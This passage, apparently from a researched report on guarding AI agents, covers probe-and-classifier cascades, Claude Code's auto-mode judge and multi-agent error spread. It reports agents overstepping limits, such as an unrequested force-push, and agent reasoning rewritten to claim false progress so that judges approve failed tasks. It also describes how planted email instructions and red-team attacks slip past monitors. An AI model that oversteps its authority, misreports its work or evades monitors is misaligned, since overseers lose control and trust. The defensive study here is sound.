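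The small classifier accounted for 77 per cent of the cascade's compute (0.33 out of 0.43) because it had to read everything. Further savings therefore had to come from this first stage, which Cunningham and colleagues replaced with a probe. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and have only recently turned them into safety monitors.

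This one works in three steps for each token of the conversation:

1. It takes the activations from every layer of the main model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results to get a score, *z*.
2. It averages the scores of the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't raise the alarm. (In live use, it keeps a running average instead, which needs only one stored number.)
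3. It converts the average into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight in the training error:

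weight of token *t* = exp(average score at *t*) / sum of exp(average score) over all tokens

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can give the innocent opening a low score without a penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a very large weight. This weighting suits a guard that checks answers as they stream, because one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

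A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses computation the main model has already done. For a version of Google's Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

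In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike the second stage of an ordinary cascade, the classifier can't overrule the probe outright, so a very strong probe signal may still block an exchange that the classifier would have allowed. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier.

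| System | Computing for the guards | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems by safety. But they show no sign that the fuller check weakened as its compute use fell, and its final version uses far less compute than the separate classifiers it replaced. So saving compute is no longer a good reason to keep a guard from reading the prompt.

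#### Why a probe adds more than another classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of guards on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the Haiku classifier paired with a second external classifier, a combination that used more computing. To find out why, the researchers compared how each guard ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the second external classifier's did. They conclude that the probe's errors are more independent, even though all three guards were trained on the same kind of data.

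This fits the finding that adding a rule layer to a judge helps more than adding a second judge, because the probe, like the rule layer, works from different evidence. However, agreement between rankings is only an indirect measure of ρ, the correlation between misses, and can't be converted into a joint miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which makes every pair look a little better than it would on new attacks.

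A probe also loses less information than an external checker does, because the activations it reads come from a model that has already processed the whole conversation. Anything in the prompt that changes the meaning of the answer may therefore be reflected in them.

### Why Claude Code's judge doesn't read the agent's explanations

Claude Code's judge sees neither the agent's own prose nor the results its tools return, and Anthropic gives a separate reason for each omission.

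The agent's prose could lead the judge to make a bad decision. An agent trying to finish its task may write that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the judge may accept this. Anthropic wants the judge to assess the agent's actions and ignore its comments on them.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how well this kind of persuasion works. The researchers took 800 records of AI agents doing tasks on websites, rewrote only the agents' reasoning, and asked judges whether each task had succeeded. In one case, the user wanted a hotel package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31, and the judge marked the task as a failure. After the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected the right date, the judge marked the same clicks and screenshots as a success. Making up progress in this way raised the rate of false approvals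 by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the rise from 27 points to 18. These judges are old now, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but hiding the agent's reasoning removes the problem whether or not they are.

Hiding tool results is meant to protect the judge from prompt injection. Web pages, files and emails reach the agent as tool results, so an outsider can plant instructions in them. An email that tells the assistant to pay a stranger may hijack the main model, but the judge never sees the email and only has to compare the proposed payment with what the user asked for. Google gives the same reason for showing Chrome's judge only metadata about the action.

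Often the judge doesn't need the hidden text. If an agent tries to send passwords to an unfamiliar website, the judge can block the action because the user never asked for it, without seeing what the agent had read. But the judge can't check where a detail came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent cancels "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, and the judge can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The same is true of the plumber's account number. Anthropic acknowledges this loss and accepts it in exchange for protection against planted instructions, so the fourth prediction is right on this point.

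#### What happened when Anthropic changed the judge's input

Anthropic tried two other versions of the judge's input on its collection of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the judge miss more of these cases. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's framing influence the verdict. When the judge saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

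Both results bear directly on the prediction, but Anthropic gives no figures for either version. Taken at face value, the first is a clear exception to the idea that hiding information from a checker reduces detections. The second is also an exception, but a less interesting one, because a judge that knows nothing about the user's wishes has little reason to approve anything.

*Gaming the Judge* found that when the agents' reasoning was removed altogether, the share of successful tasks that judges recognised as successful fell by up to 13 percentage points. Anthropic's test didn't show this drop. The difference may lie in how much an action reveals by itself. A click on a web page means little without an explanation of what the agent was trying to do, whereas a payment call includes the payee and the amount. Hiding the reasoning is therefore safer for a payment tool than for an agent that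 clicks on a screen.

### A second look at the same evidence

Claude Code's judge works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the transcript and writes a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks, the same model rereads the transcript, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before giving a verdict.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real traffic) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
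|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

It may seem odd that careful reasoning more than doubles the misses. But the second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but never catch a new one. If *x* is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases, then

6.6% + 93.4% × *x* = 17%

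which gives an *x* of about 11 per cent. For the artificial data thefts, the same sum gives about 4 per cent. Meanwhile the second stage releases about 95 per cent of the false alarms. Most traffic is harmless, so this looks like a sensible trade. A judge that blocked one harmless action in twelve would soon annoy people enough to switch it off, as some Codex users did with their approval requests.

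The 17 per cent figure represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. It also dates from March 2026, when the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November the default was Claude Sonnet 5, and the two models made very different errors in Yang's tests.

The hidden text doesn't explain most of these misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but misread the user's consent. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the judge took this as permission for a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the transcript contained everything it needed to decide correctly. Anthropic has tried rewording the judge's instructions but hasn't found a version that does more good than harm.

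*Ajar* (2026), an independent test of several defenses for agents, also found that the judge depends on the user's words. When the researchers put the instruction to make a particular call in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call. They had to place the instruction elsewhere to get a verdict on the call itself. A judge that checks actions against the user's wishes should behave roughly this way, but it gives little protection if someone else can write in the user's place, or if the user asks for something disastrous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial solution. There is now a category of actions that the judge should never approve, even if the user asks, and it includes sending private data outside the user's environment.

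A checker can also lose the user's instructions. If a user writes "don't push", Anthropic has the judge treat that as a reason to block, but the instruction is stored only in the transcript, which the judge rereads at every check. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code shortens it and may remove the message. An email assistant with the same design could lose the instruction "don't pay anyone before Friday" while it still applies. Anthropic advises putting any boundary that has to hold into the rule layer, which doesn't depend on the transcript.

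### When one agent gives instructions to another

A judge that trusts the user's messages must identify which messages come from the user. This is harder when the main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, because the main agent's instruction then appears where the user's message would normally be. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to tidy the mailbox, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete everything from before 2025. The deletion would look like exactly what the user had ordered to a judge that read only the subagent's conversation.

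Claude Code therefore checks the work at three points:

- **Before the subagent starts**, the judge compares the task with the original conversation and can refuse it. This is the last moment at which the instruction is still recognisable as the main agent's own idea.
- **While the subagent works**, each of its actions goes through the same rules and checks as the main agent's.
- **When it finishes**, the judge reviews what it did, along with its final report. A subagent with a harmless task may have read a planted instruction on the way.

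If the judge finds a problem in the last check, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. The judge doesn't otherwise read agent-written prose, but here it must inspect the report to decide whether it is safe to pass on. It can do this without treating the report's claims as true.

These checks address a problem that exists only because the system is split. The subagent's conversation contains no false statement, and each component may be working properly, but the handoff has removed the information about who asked for what. The first check avoids this by running before the handoff, while that information is still available. Anthropic hasn't published separate miss rates for the handoff checks, so it isn't clear how often they succeed.

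### Context from a source the judge can rely on

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the judge might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the judge had too little information about the user's environment. The lack of information turned out to be partly fixable.

In a two-week pilot in 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and tested whether auto mode would block them. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists "monitor visibility", or how much the monitor sees, among the main difficulties. A monitor needs the important details, but longer input is more likely to contain planted instructions, costs more and takes longer to process, and its length alone can make a model less accurate.

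Anthropic strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more context about the environment it was protecting: whether a code repository is public or private, whether it holds work the user hasn't saved to its history, and which kinds of data may go where. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

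The attacks that Apollo held back are the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the judge to them. But the rules about data are instructions rather than facts about the environment, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from context alone. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the new version, and a judge that had only become stricter would also have missed fewer attacks. The 7 per cent can't be compared with the earlier 17 per cent, because it comes from deliberate attacks written for a test, while the earlier figure comes from 52 cases of real agents overstepping.

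Tool results made the judge worse, but facts about the repository made it better, probably because of how they reach the judge. Anthropic has Claude Code itself check for unsaved work before any command that would discard it, and pass the result to the judge. The agent neither runs this check nor describes the result. Claude Code also reports new files that the repository's settings would leave out, so those settings can't hide files from the judge.

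In other cases, the judge makes the agent supply the missing fact in a form the judge can check. For example, a deletion command may refer to its target by a variable, a short name that stands for the real location. If the judge's transcript doesn't give the variable's value, the judge blocks the command, and the agent can repeat it with the full location written out. The payment note "amount as agreed above" has the same kind of gap, but here the judge blocks the action instead of guessing what the reference means.

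In both systems, then, extra information helps a checker if it comes from a source the checker can rely on, and it can do harm if it comes from the party being checked or from a stranger. The exchange classifier fits this rule even though the prompt it reads may come from an attacker. It needs the prompt only as a record of what the main model was answering, and that record is genuine whoever wrote the prompt. An attacker can make the prompt confusing, but it has to stay clear enough for the main model to follow.

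An agent can change its explanation without changing its action. It can write that the user approved a payment, or leave that out, and the payment is the same. The text of an email is some evidence, since it shows whether the account number was really there, but a checker that reads the email also reads whatever else the sender included. If someone could rewrite a text to influence the verdict without changing what the system is about to do, the checker is better off without that text, or with only the facts that ordinary code can extract from it.

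Even material from a harmless source can mislead a checker. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added ordinary Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests and gave them to five guard models. The passages contained no attack and didn't make the requests less harmful, but the guards changed their verdicts on about 11 per cent of the requests, and 72 per cent of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guards checked answers instead, about 8 per cent of verdicts changed. One passage caused most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. The share of verdicts changed ranged from 3 to 24 per cent across the guards, which are all 2025 models or older. Still, it seems worth leaving out information that has no bearing on the decision, even when nobody has tampered with it.

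Claude Code doesn't follow the rule perfectly either. Anthropic has the judge ignore any auto mode settings stored in a project's own folder, because whoever supplied the project could have used them to grant permissions. But the judge does read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that can also come with a project. This conveniently lets one line, such as "never force push", apply to both the agent and the judge, but it also gives the author of a downloaded project some influence over the checker. The judge can also see too little. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the judge and the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the judge reads the command but not the answer. It then assumes the repository is private unless the repository's address and name, or something else in the transcript, indicate otherwise.

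Applied to the email assistant, the rule would mean keeping the plumber's email away from the judge and having ordinary code look up the few facts that matter. The code could report that the account number appears on an invoice from an address the user has written to before, and that the invoice is for $240. The judge could then tell where the number came from without reading anything else the sender wrote. It still couldn't tell whether someone had broken into the plumber's mailbox and changed the number, but a judge that read the whole email probably couldn't either.

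## How do errors spread from one model to the next?

In one Google Cloud outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that the User-ID service was using 0 units of a resource. The system that sets quotas treated the 0 as the expected load and cut the service's quota. The User-ID service went down, which also affected YouTube and Gmail. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a kind of failure in which every system involved follows its own specification.

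The fifth prediction is that errors cross interfaces unless something stops them. Here the error crossed because the quota system could not distinguish "no load" from "no data".

### When every part works as designed

Tang and colleagues call these *cross-system interaction failures*. They occur when two systems interpret a message, a setting or a procedure differently, so an engineer who examines either system alone will find nothing wrong. Engineers can rehearse a guard outage, in which one part stops, by switching off a service, but an interaction failure appears only while both systems are running.

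Tang and colleagues read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and attributed 11 of them, or 20 per cent, to such disagreements. The median outage lasted 106 minutes and the longest 19 hours. Eight of the 11 also damaged other services. Cloud companies tend to publish only their worst incidents, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't apply to failures in general.

The public reports gave few technical details. To study causes, the researchers collected 120 cases from seven open-source systems that companies often run together.

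| What the systems disagreed about | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 51% | A storage system gives compressed files a size of −1, but the program reading them requires a size of 0 or more |
| Configuration and monitoring | 32% | Two systems interpret the same settings differently |
| Control, such as scheduling | 17% | A program repeats its requests every half-second to a resource manager that needs longer to answer, until more than 4,000 pile up |

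Most of the data cases (82 per cent) concerned metadata, such as names, addresses and formats. In the configuration cases, one system often silently overwrote another's settings. Developers fixed 42 per cent of all the cases by adding a check or an error handler, which usually left the underlying mismatch in place. Testing two systems together works better. Tang and colleagues found 15 new discrepancies when they tested one pair this way.

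Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 missile programs with John Knight, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can't tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve connects to and when it opens. A part can therefore be perfectly reliable and still contribute to an accident. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the system.

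Suppose the email assistant's main model writes amounts in cents, so the plumber's bill is 24000. The rule layer also works in cents, so it reads this as $240 and allows the payment. But the payment tool works in dollars, so it sends $24,000. All three components would pass their own tests. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a similar mistake, when one team used metric units and another used US units.

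Splitting a system creates more places for such disagreements. Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, observe that as engineers divide cloud software more finely, each part gets simpler but the interactions between parts get more complex and varied. This drawback of splitting won't show up in tests of the guard model alone.

### Wrong, fluent and accepted

About three-quarters of the 120 cases ended in a crash, which is bad for users but stops the error from spreading. The program that received a file size of −1 halted because its code required a valid size.

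Language models rarely halt like this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts a traditional program, which can throw an exception where it fails, with an agent that makes a bad decision early on and shows no sign of it until many steps later. (An *exception* is a signal that interrupts a program's normal operation.)

Suppose the main model misreads the plumber's $240 invoice as $420. Its proposal has a payee, an account and an amount in the correct format. The rule layer passes it because $420 is under the $500 cap. The judge doesn't receive the invoice, so it can't check the amount. The tool pays, the assistant tells the plumber that $420 is on its way, and the monthly summary lists a $420 plumbing bill. Anyone who investigates later will find several records that agree because they all come from the same misreading. If the assistant uses past bills to decide what looks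 normal, the mistake will also make the next inflated invoice look more plausible.

Ordinary software has self-sustaining faults too. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) study faults that spread across components and then reproduce themselves, much like the retries that kept the judge overloaded. Those faults eventually become obvious because they use up capacity, but a wrong amount in a summary can go unnoticed because it uses up none.

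Later steps may ignore an error even when they have evidence of it. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which a company's policy lets ordinary accounts staff handle invoices under $25,000, but the agent's instruction file still gives the old limit of $50,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice down the ordinary route. According to *TRACE*, this error leads one later step to ignore a field stating that the purchasing department must review the invoice, and the next step to ignore a field stating that approval is still pending.

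In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Letting the agents criticise each other didn't reliably help, because in another case the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that capable models make this worse, since they write more persuasive explanations and defer to each other more. It reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost nothing. It is a position paper, and the evidence that stronger models share more mistakes is mixed, so its claim about capable models is best treated as a hypothesis.

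Some bad messages cause visible failures. *MASLab* (2025) found that badly formatted messages caused between 22 and 57 per cent of a team framework's failures on three tests when it ran on a small Qwen model. The system produced no final answer in these cases, so the operator would notice. Newer models probably make fewer formatting mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be silent.

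The damage also depends on which component goes wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, took teams built on GPT-4o and secretly gave one agent a weaker model. In programming tasks, weakening the agent that wrote the code cut the scores of three frameworks by 20, 78 and 79 per cent. Weakening any other agent in those frameworks made no difference. The other agents, including those that evaluated the code, didn't make up for a bad programmer. The evaluators probably caught few errors even when they ran on GPT-4o, since giving one of them a much weaker model didn't change the scores.

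### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task takes ten steps. Each one turns a correct input into a correct output 98 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the final result. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So a 2 per cent error rate per step becomes an 18 per cent failure rate for the task. Now add a checker after every step that catches half the errors and gets them corrected. The error rate per step falls to 1 per cent, and the chain succeeds with probability

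0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

| Checker after each step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| Catches half the errors | 90% | 61% |
| Catches a fifth of the errors | 85% | 45% |

A single check at the end that caught and repaired half of the faulty results would bring the ten-step chain to 91 per cent correct results, with a tenth as many checks as checking every step. That is much more efficient for a report or a piece of code, but it is no use for a chain that sends a payment at step six, because the check would come after the payment.

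Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a related formula for several workers that report to a central hub. Like the chain formula, it assumes that a single surviving error spoils the final result. It also assumes that the workers' errors are unrelated and that the hub detects every error at the same rate. Neither of these two assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and they distort the result in opposite directions.

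Related errors make the 82 per cent figure too low. If a few hard tasks cause most of the mistakes, the errors cluster in fewer runs, and more runs finish without any. In the extreme case, where the ten steps all succeed or all fail together, 98 per cent of runs succeed. But the figure for the checker is probably too high. A checker that catches half the errors in a test set may catch far fewer of the main model's own errors if the two models have similar blind spots. The last row of the table shows how little of the benefit remains if it catches only a fifth.

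The arithmetic also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier error on its own. If later steps usually did, the fifth prediction would be wrong, so it needs to be checked against measurements.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, giving 260 combinations in total. The tools, the instructions and the total amount of computation stayed the same, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

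| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
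| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They aren't failure rates, so they support the prediction less strongly than they appear to, although *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites two of them, 17.2 and 4.4, next to a formula for failure rates. A single agent already failed 53 per cent of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often, let alone 17 times.

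Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that failed tasks rose by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply a factor of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. After the researchers controlled for other differences between the arrangements, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance by itself. The independent agents never exchange messages, so their result shows the effect of combining answers without comparing them first, rather than of one agent misleading another.

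The study's counts of factual errors are better evidence. On average, teams that used an orchestrator or debate made 22.7 per cent fewer of these errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. An orchestrator was especially good at preventing omissions, in which an agent fails to use something already established. The omission rate was 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. Hybrid teams had more trouble with accumulated rounding errors than single agents, and Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute this to errors spreading between the agents. These results support the prediction, but the effect is modest, and adding a channel between agents can spread one kind of error while a check reduces another.

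Centralised teams made fewer factual errors but completed about as many tasks as single agents. Coordination probably offset the benefit. They needed almost four times as many turns, an overhead similar to those Mieczkowski and colleagues measured.

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team completed 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 35 per cent for one agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials into place and craft it. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already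 see the inventory. Teams also did slightly worse on a set of real programming problems.

The study's most robust finding was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. The models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. If the threshold still applies, single agents using today's better models exceed it on more kinds of task.

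### Failed handoffs and failed checks

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared results between arrangements, while for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the records of individual runs. They identified 14 types of failure by working with six expert annotators on seven frameworks. They then used a language model to label 1,642 records by type of failure.

| Category | Share of failures |
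|---|---|
| Design of the system, such as an agent disobeying its task specification | 44% |
| Between agents, such as not asking about an ambiguous request | 32% |
| Verification, such as a missing or incorrect check | 24% |

More than half of the failures therefore involved a handoff or a check. The share for handoffs is somewhat too high because it includes cases where an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the exact shares are probably out of date.

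Among verification failures, incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones. An incorrect check can do more harm than no check, because the next component receives the error marked as approved. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved a bad output in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With two other models, the figures were 83 against 43 per cent and 94 against 50 per cent. Hard tasks may cause both the bad approvals and the failures, so these differences don't prove that better checks would have prevented the failures.

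Cemri and colleagues studied teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information, as the assistants of a customer and a plumber might. The failures it lists include relying on corroboration nobody has checked and "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem but the system does nothing differently, so the error isn't stopped. The same failure can occur when Azure's content filter reports its own outage in a field that the application never reads.

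### Do separate parts make faults easier to find?

A split system should make it easier for an operator to trace the $420 back to its source, because each component has a name and its own log.

Engineers locate failures in ordinary distributed systems with *tracing*. The system gives each request an identification number, and every service passes the number on with its own calls. Each service also records what called it, when, and how the call ended. Engineers can assemble these records into a tree and find the call that returned an error or took too long. Tracing isn't a complete solution even in these systems. The partial failures that Lou and colleagues studied usually took days to diagnose, and in an interaction failure there may be no faulty service to find.

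An operator can trace the email assistant in the same way, but the trace of the $420 payment would show that every call finished on time and returned no error. A person or a model would still have to read the messages to find the wrong one.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams. For each one, experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The three experts spent 84 hours on the labelling, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. The best automatic method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for naming the step only 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, with about 90 to 130 steps,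 accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero.

Those logs recorded what the agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete records and was considerably more accurate at identifying the faulty step. Removing the inputs and the description of the system cut this accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised it to 33 per cent. An operator who wants to find faults should therefore log what crosses each interface in both directions.

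| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, outputs only | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Xu and Gao, errors planted by researchers | 311 | not tested | 56–59% |
| Xu and Gao, natural failures | 55 | not tested | 54.5% |

The last two rows come from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). The table isn't evidence of steady progress, because the tests used different tasks and logs of different lengths. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on the planted errors. On the natural failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for the best result among models without special training, with 30 out of 55. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

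Planted errors are convenient because researchers know which step is wrong. *ReCast* (2026) describes one large collection, Who&When Pro, made up of successful runs that failed after one error was inserted into each. But Xu and Gao found that inserted errors leave traces in the wording. A simple program that read the words in one step at a time, without seeing the task or any other step, found the error in all 311 runs from one system. Models trained on runs with the errors labelled also scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added harmless text after the error. A similar word-based program found only 20 per cent of the natural failures. Operators therefore have reason to distrust a product that advertises near-perfect fault-finding on planted errors.

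None of this shows that splitting a system makes its faults easier to locate. One of the three systems Chen and colleagues studied was a single-agent programming system. Their standard method found the right step in 29.6 per cent of its failures, compared with 30.6 and 30.8 per cent for the two multi-agent systems. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that faults were easier to locate in the multi-agent systems. Locating faults is even harder when several agents are responsible. In another test that Xu and Gao examined, GPT-4.1 identified the exact set of faulty agents only 21 per cent of the time.

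Part of the difficulty is that "the faulty step" can have more than one reasonable definition. Suppose the judge had been given the invoice and told to check the amount, but approved the $420 anyway. Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame the main model, which made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the judge, because the system could still have recovered until the judge missed the error. Fixing either mistake would have prevented the wrong payment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should accept several valid answers, and reports that models do well by that standard when asked repeatedly. That seems like the more useful test for an engineer who wants a short list of things to fix, but it is less useful for deciding which supplier should pay the user back.

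Fault-finding also works better over many failures than on a single one. In the one hand-built team that Zhang, Yin and colleagues examined most closely, all three of their methods identified the agent responsible for the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual failures. An operator with thousands of logged failures could use the combined results to decide which component to improve first.

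The operator can use ordinary code instead of a model to find errors in facts with a fixed form, such as amounts, dates and account numbers. The code could copy the amount from the invoice and compare it with the amount at every later interface. The first mismatch would show where $240 became $420, and if the code ran before the payment tool, it would also stop the payment. It wouldn't help with an ambiguous request such as "settle up with the plumber", because every amount would match its invoice even if the main model paid the wrong invoices.

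## Does separation limit the damage a compromised model can do?

Adding a judge doesn't change which actions the main model can request. If the model accepts a forged invoice and the judge approves the payment, the payment still goes through. Designers can also split a system to reduce each model's authority, for example by letting one model read email and allowing only another to start payments. The sixth prediction, that narrow permissions limit damage, is about this second kind of split.

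A watcher makes harm less likely, whereas a permission limits how much harm can happen, and this difference matters most against an attacker who keeps trying. If a judge misses 10 per cent of forged invoices and its misses are unrelated, an attacker who sends 30 different forgeries has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9³⁰). The $500 monthly cap in the rule layer applies however many forgeries get past the judge.

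### Evidence from operating systems and browsers

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, and an attacker who exploits a serious bug in any of them may take over the whole machine. A *microkernel* keeps only basic functions in the kernel, which takes about 9,000 lines in the case of seL4. The rest of the operating system, such as device drivers and the file system, runs as separate programs with only the permissions they need.

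Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much this design would help. They assessed what each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 would have done to a security-sensitive application on a hypothetical microkernel system with all of Linux's functions. Two of the researchers classified each vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. They could not classify three vulnerabilities because too little information was public.

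| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 33 | 29% |
| Removed if engineers have also proved the kernel correct | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to interrupting one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but the attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unchanged | 5 | 4% |

About 96 per cent of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical, although the largest group would still have done real harm. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. They assumed that the application protects itself from the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files, which many existing applications don't do. Heiser helped develop seL4 and so had an interest in the result, but the team published its classification of every vulnerability.

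One of the five unchanged cases was in a touchscreen driver. The driver's permission looked narrow, but it covered a set of wires shared with other parts of the phone. An attacker could use those wires to replace the software that starts the phone before the kernel runs, and that software could undo every other limit.

Browsers provide similar evidence. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how Google divided Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, into two parts. The rendering engine interprets web pages and can't open the user's files. The "browser kernel" handles files, the network and the screen. To test the division, they classified 129 vulnerabilities fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run any program, and 38 of the 54 (70 per cent) would have been in the restricted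 rendering engine.

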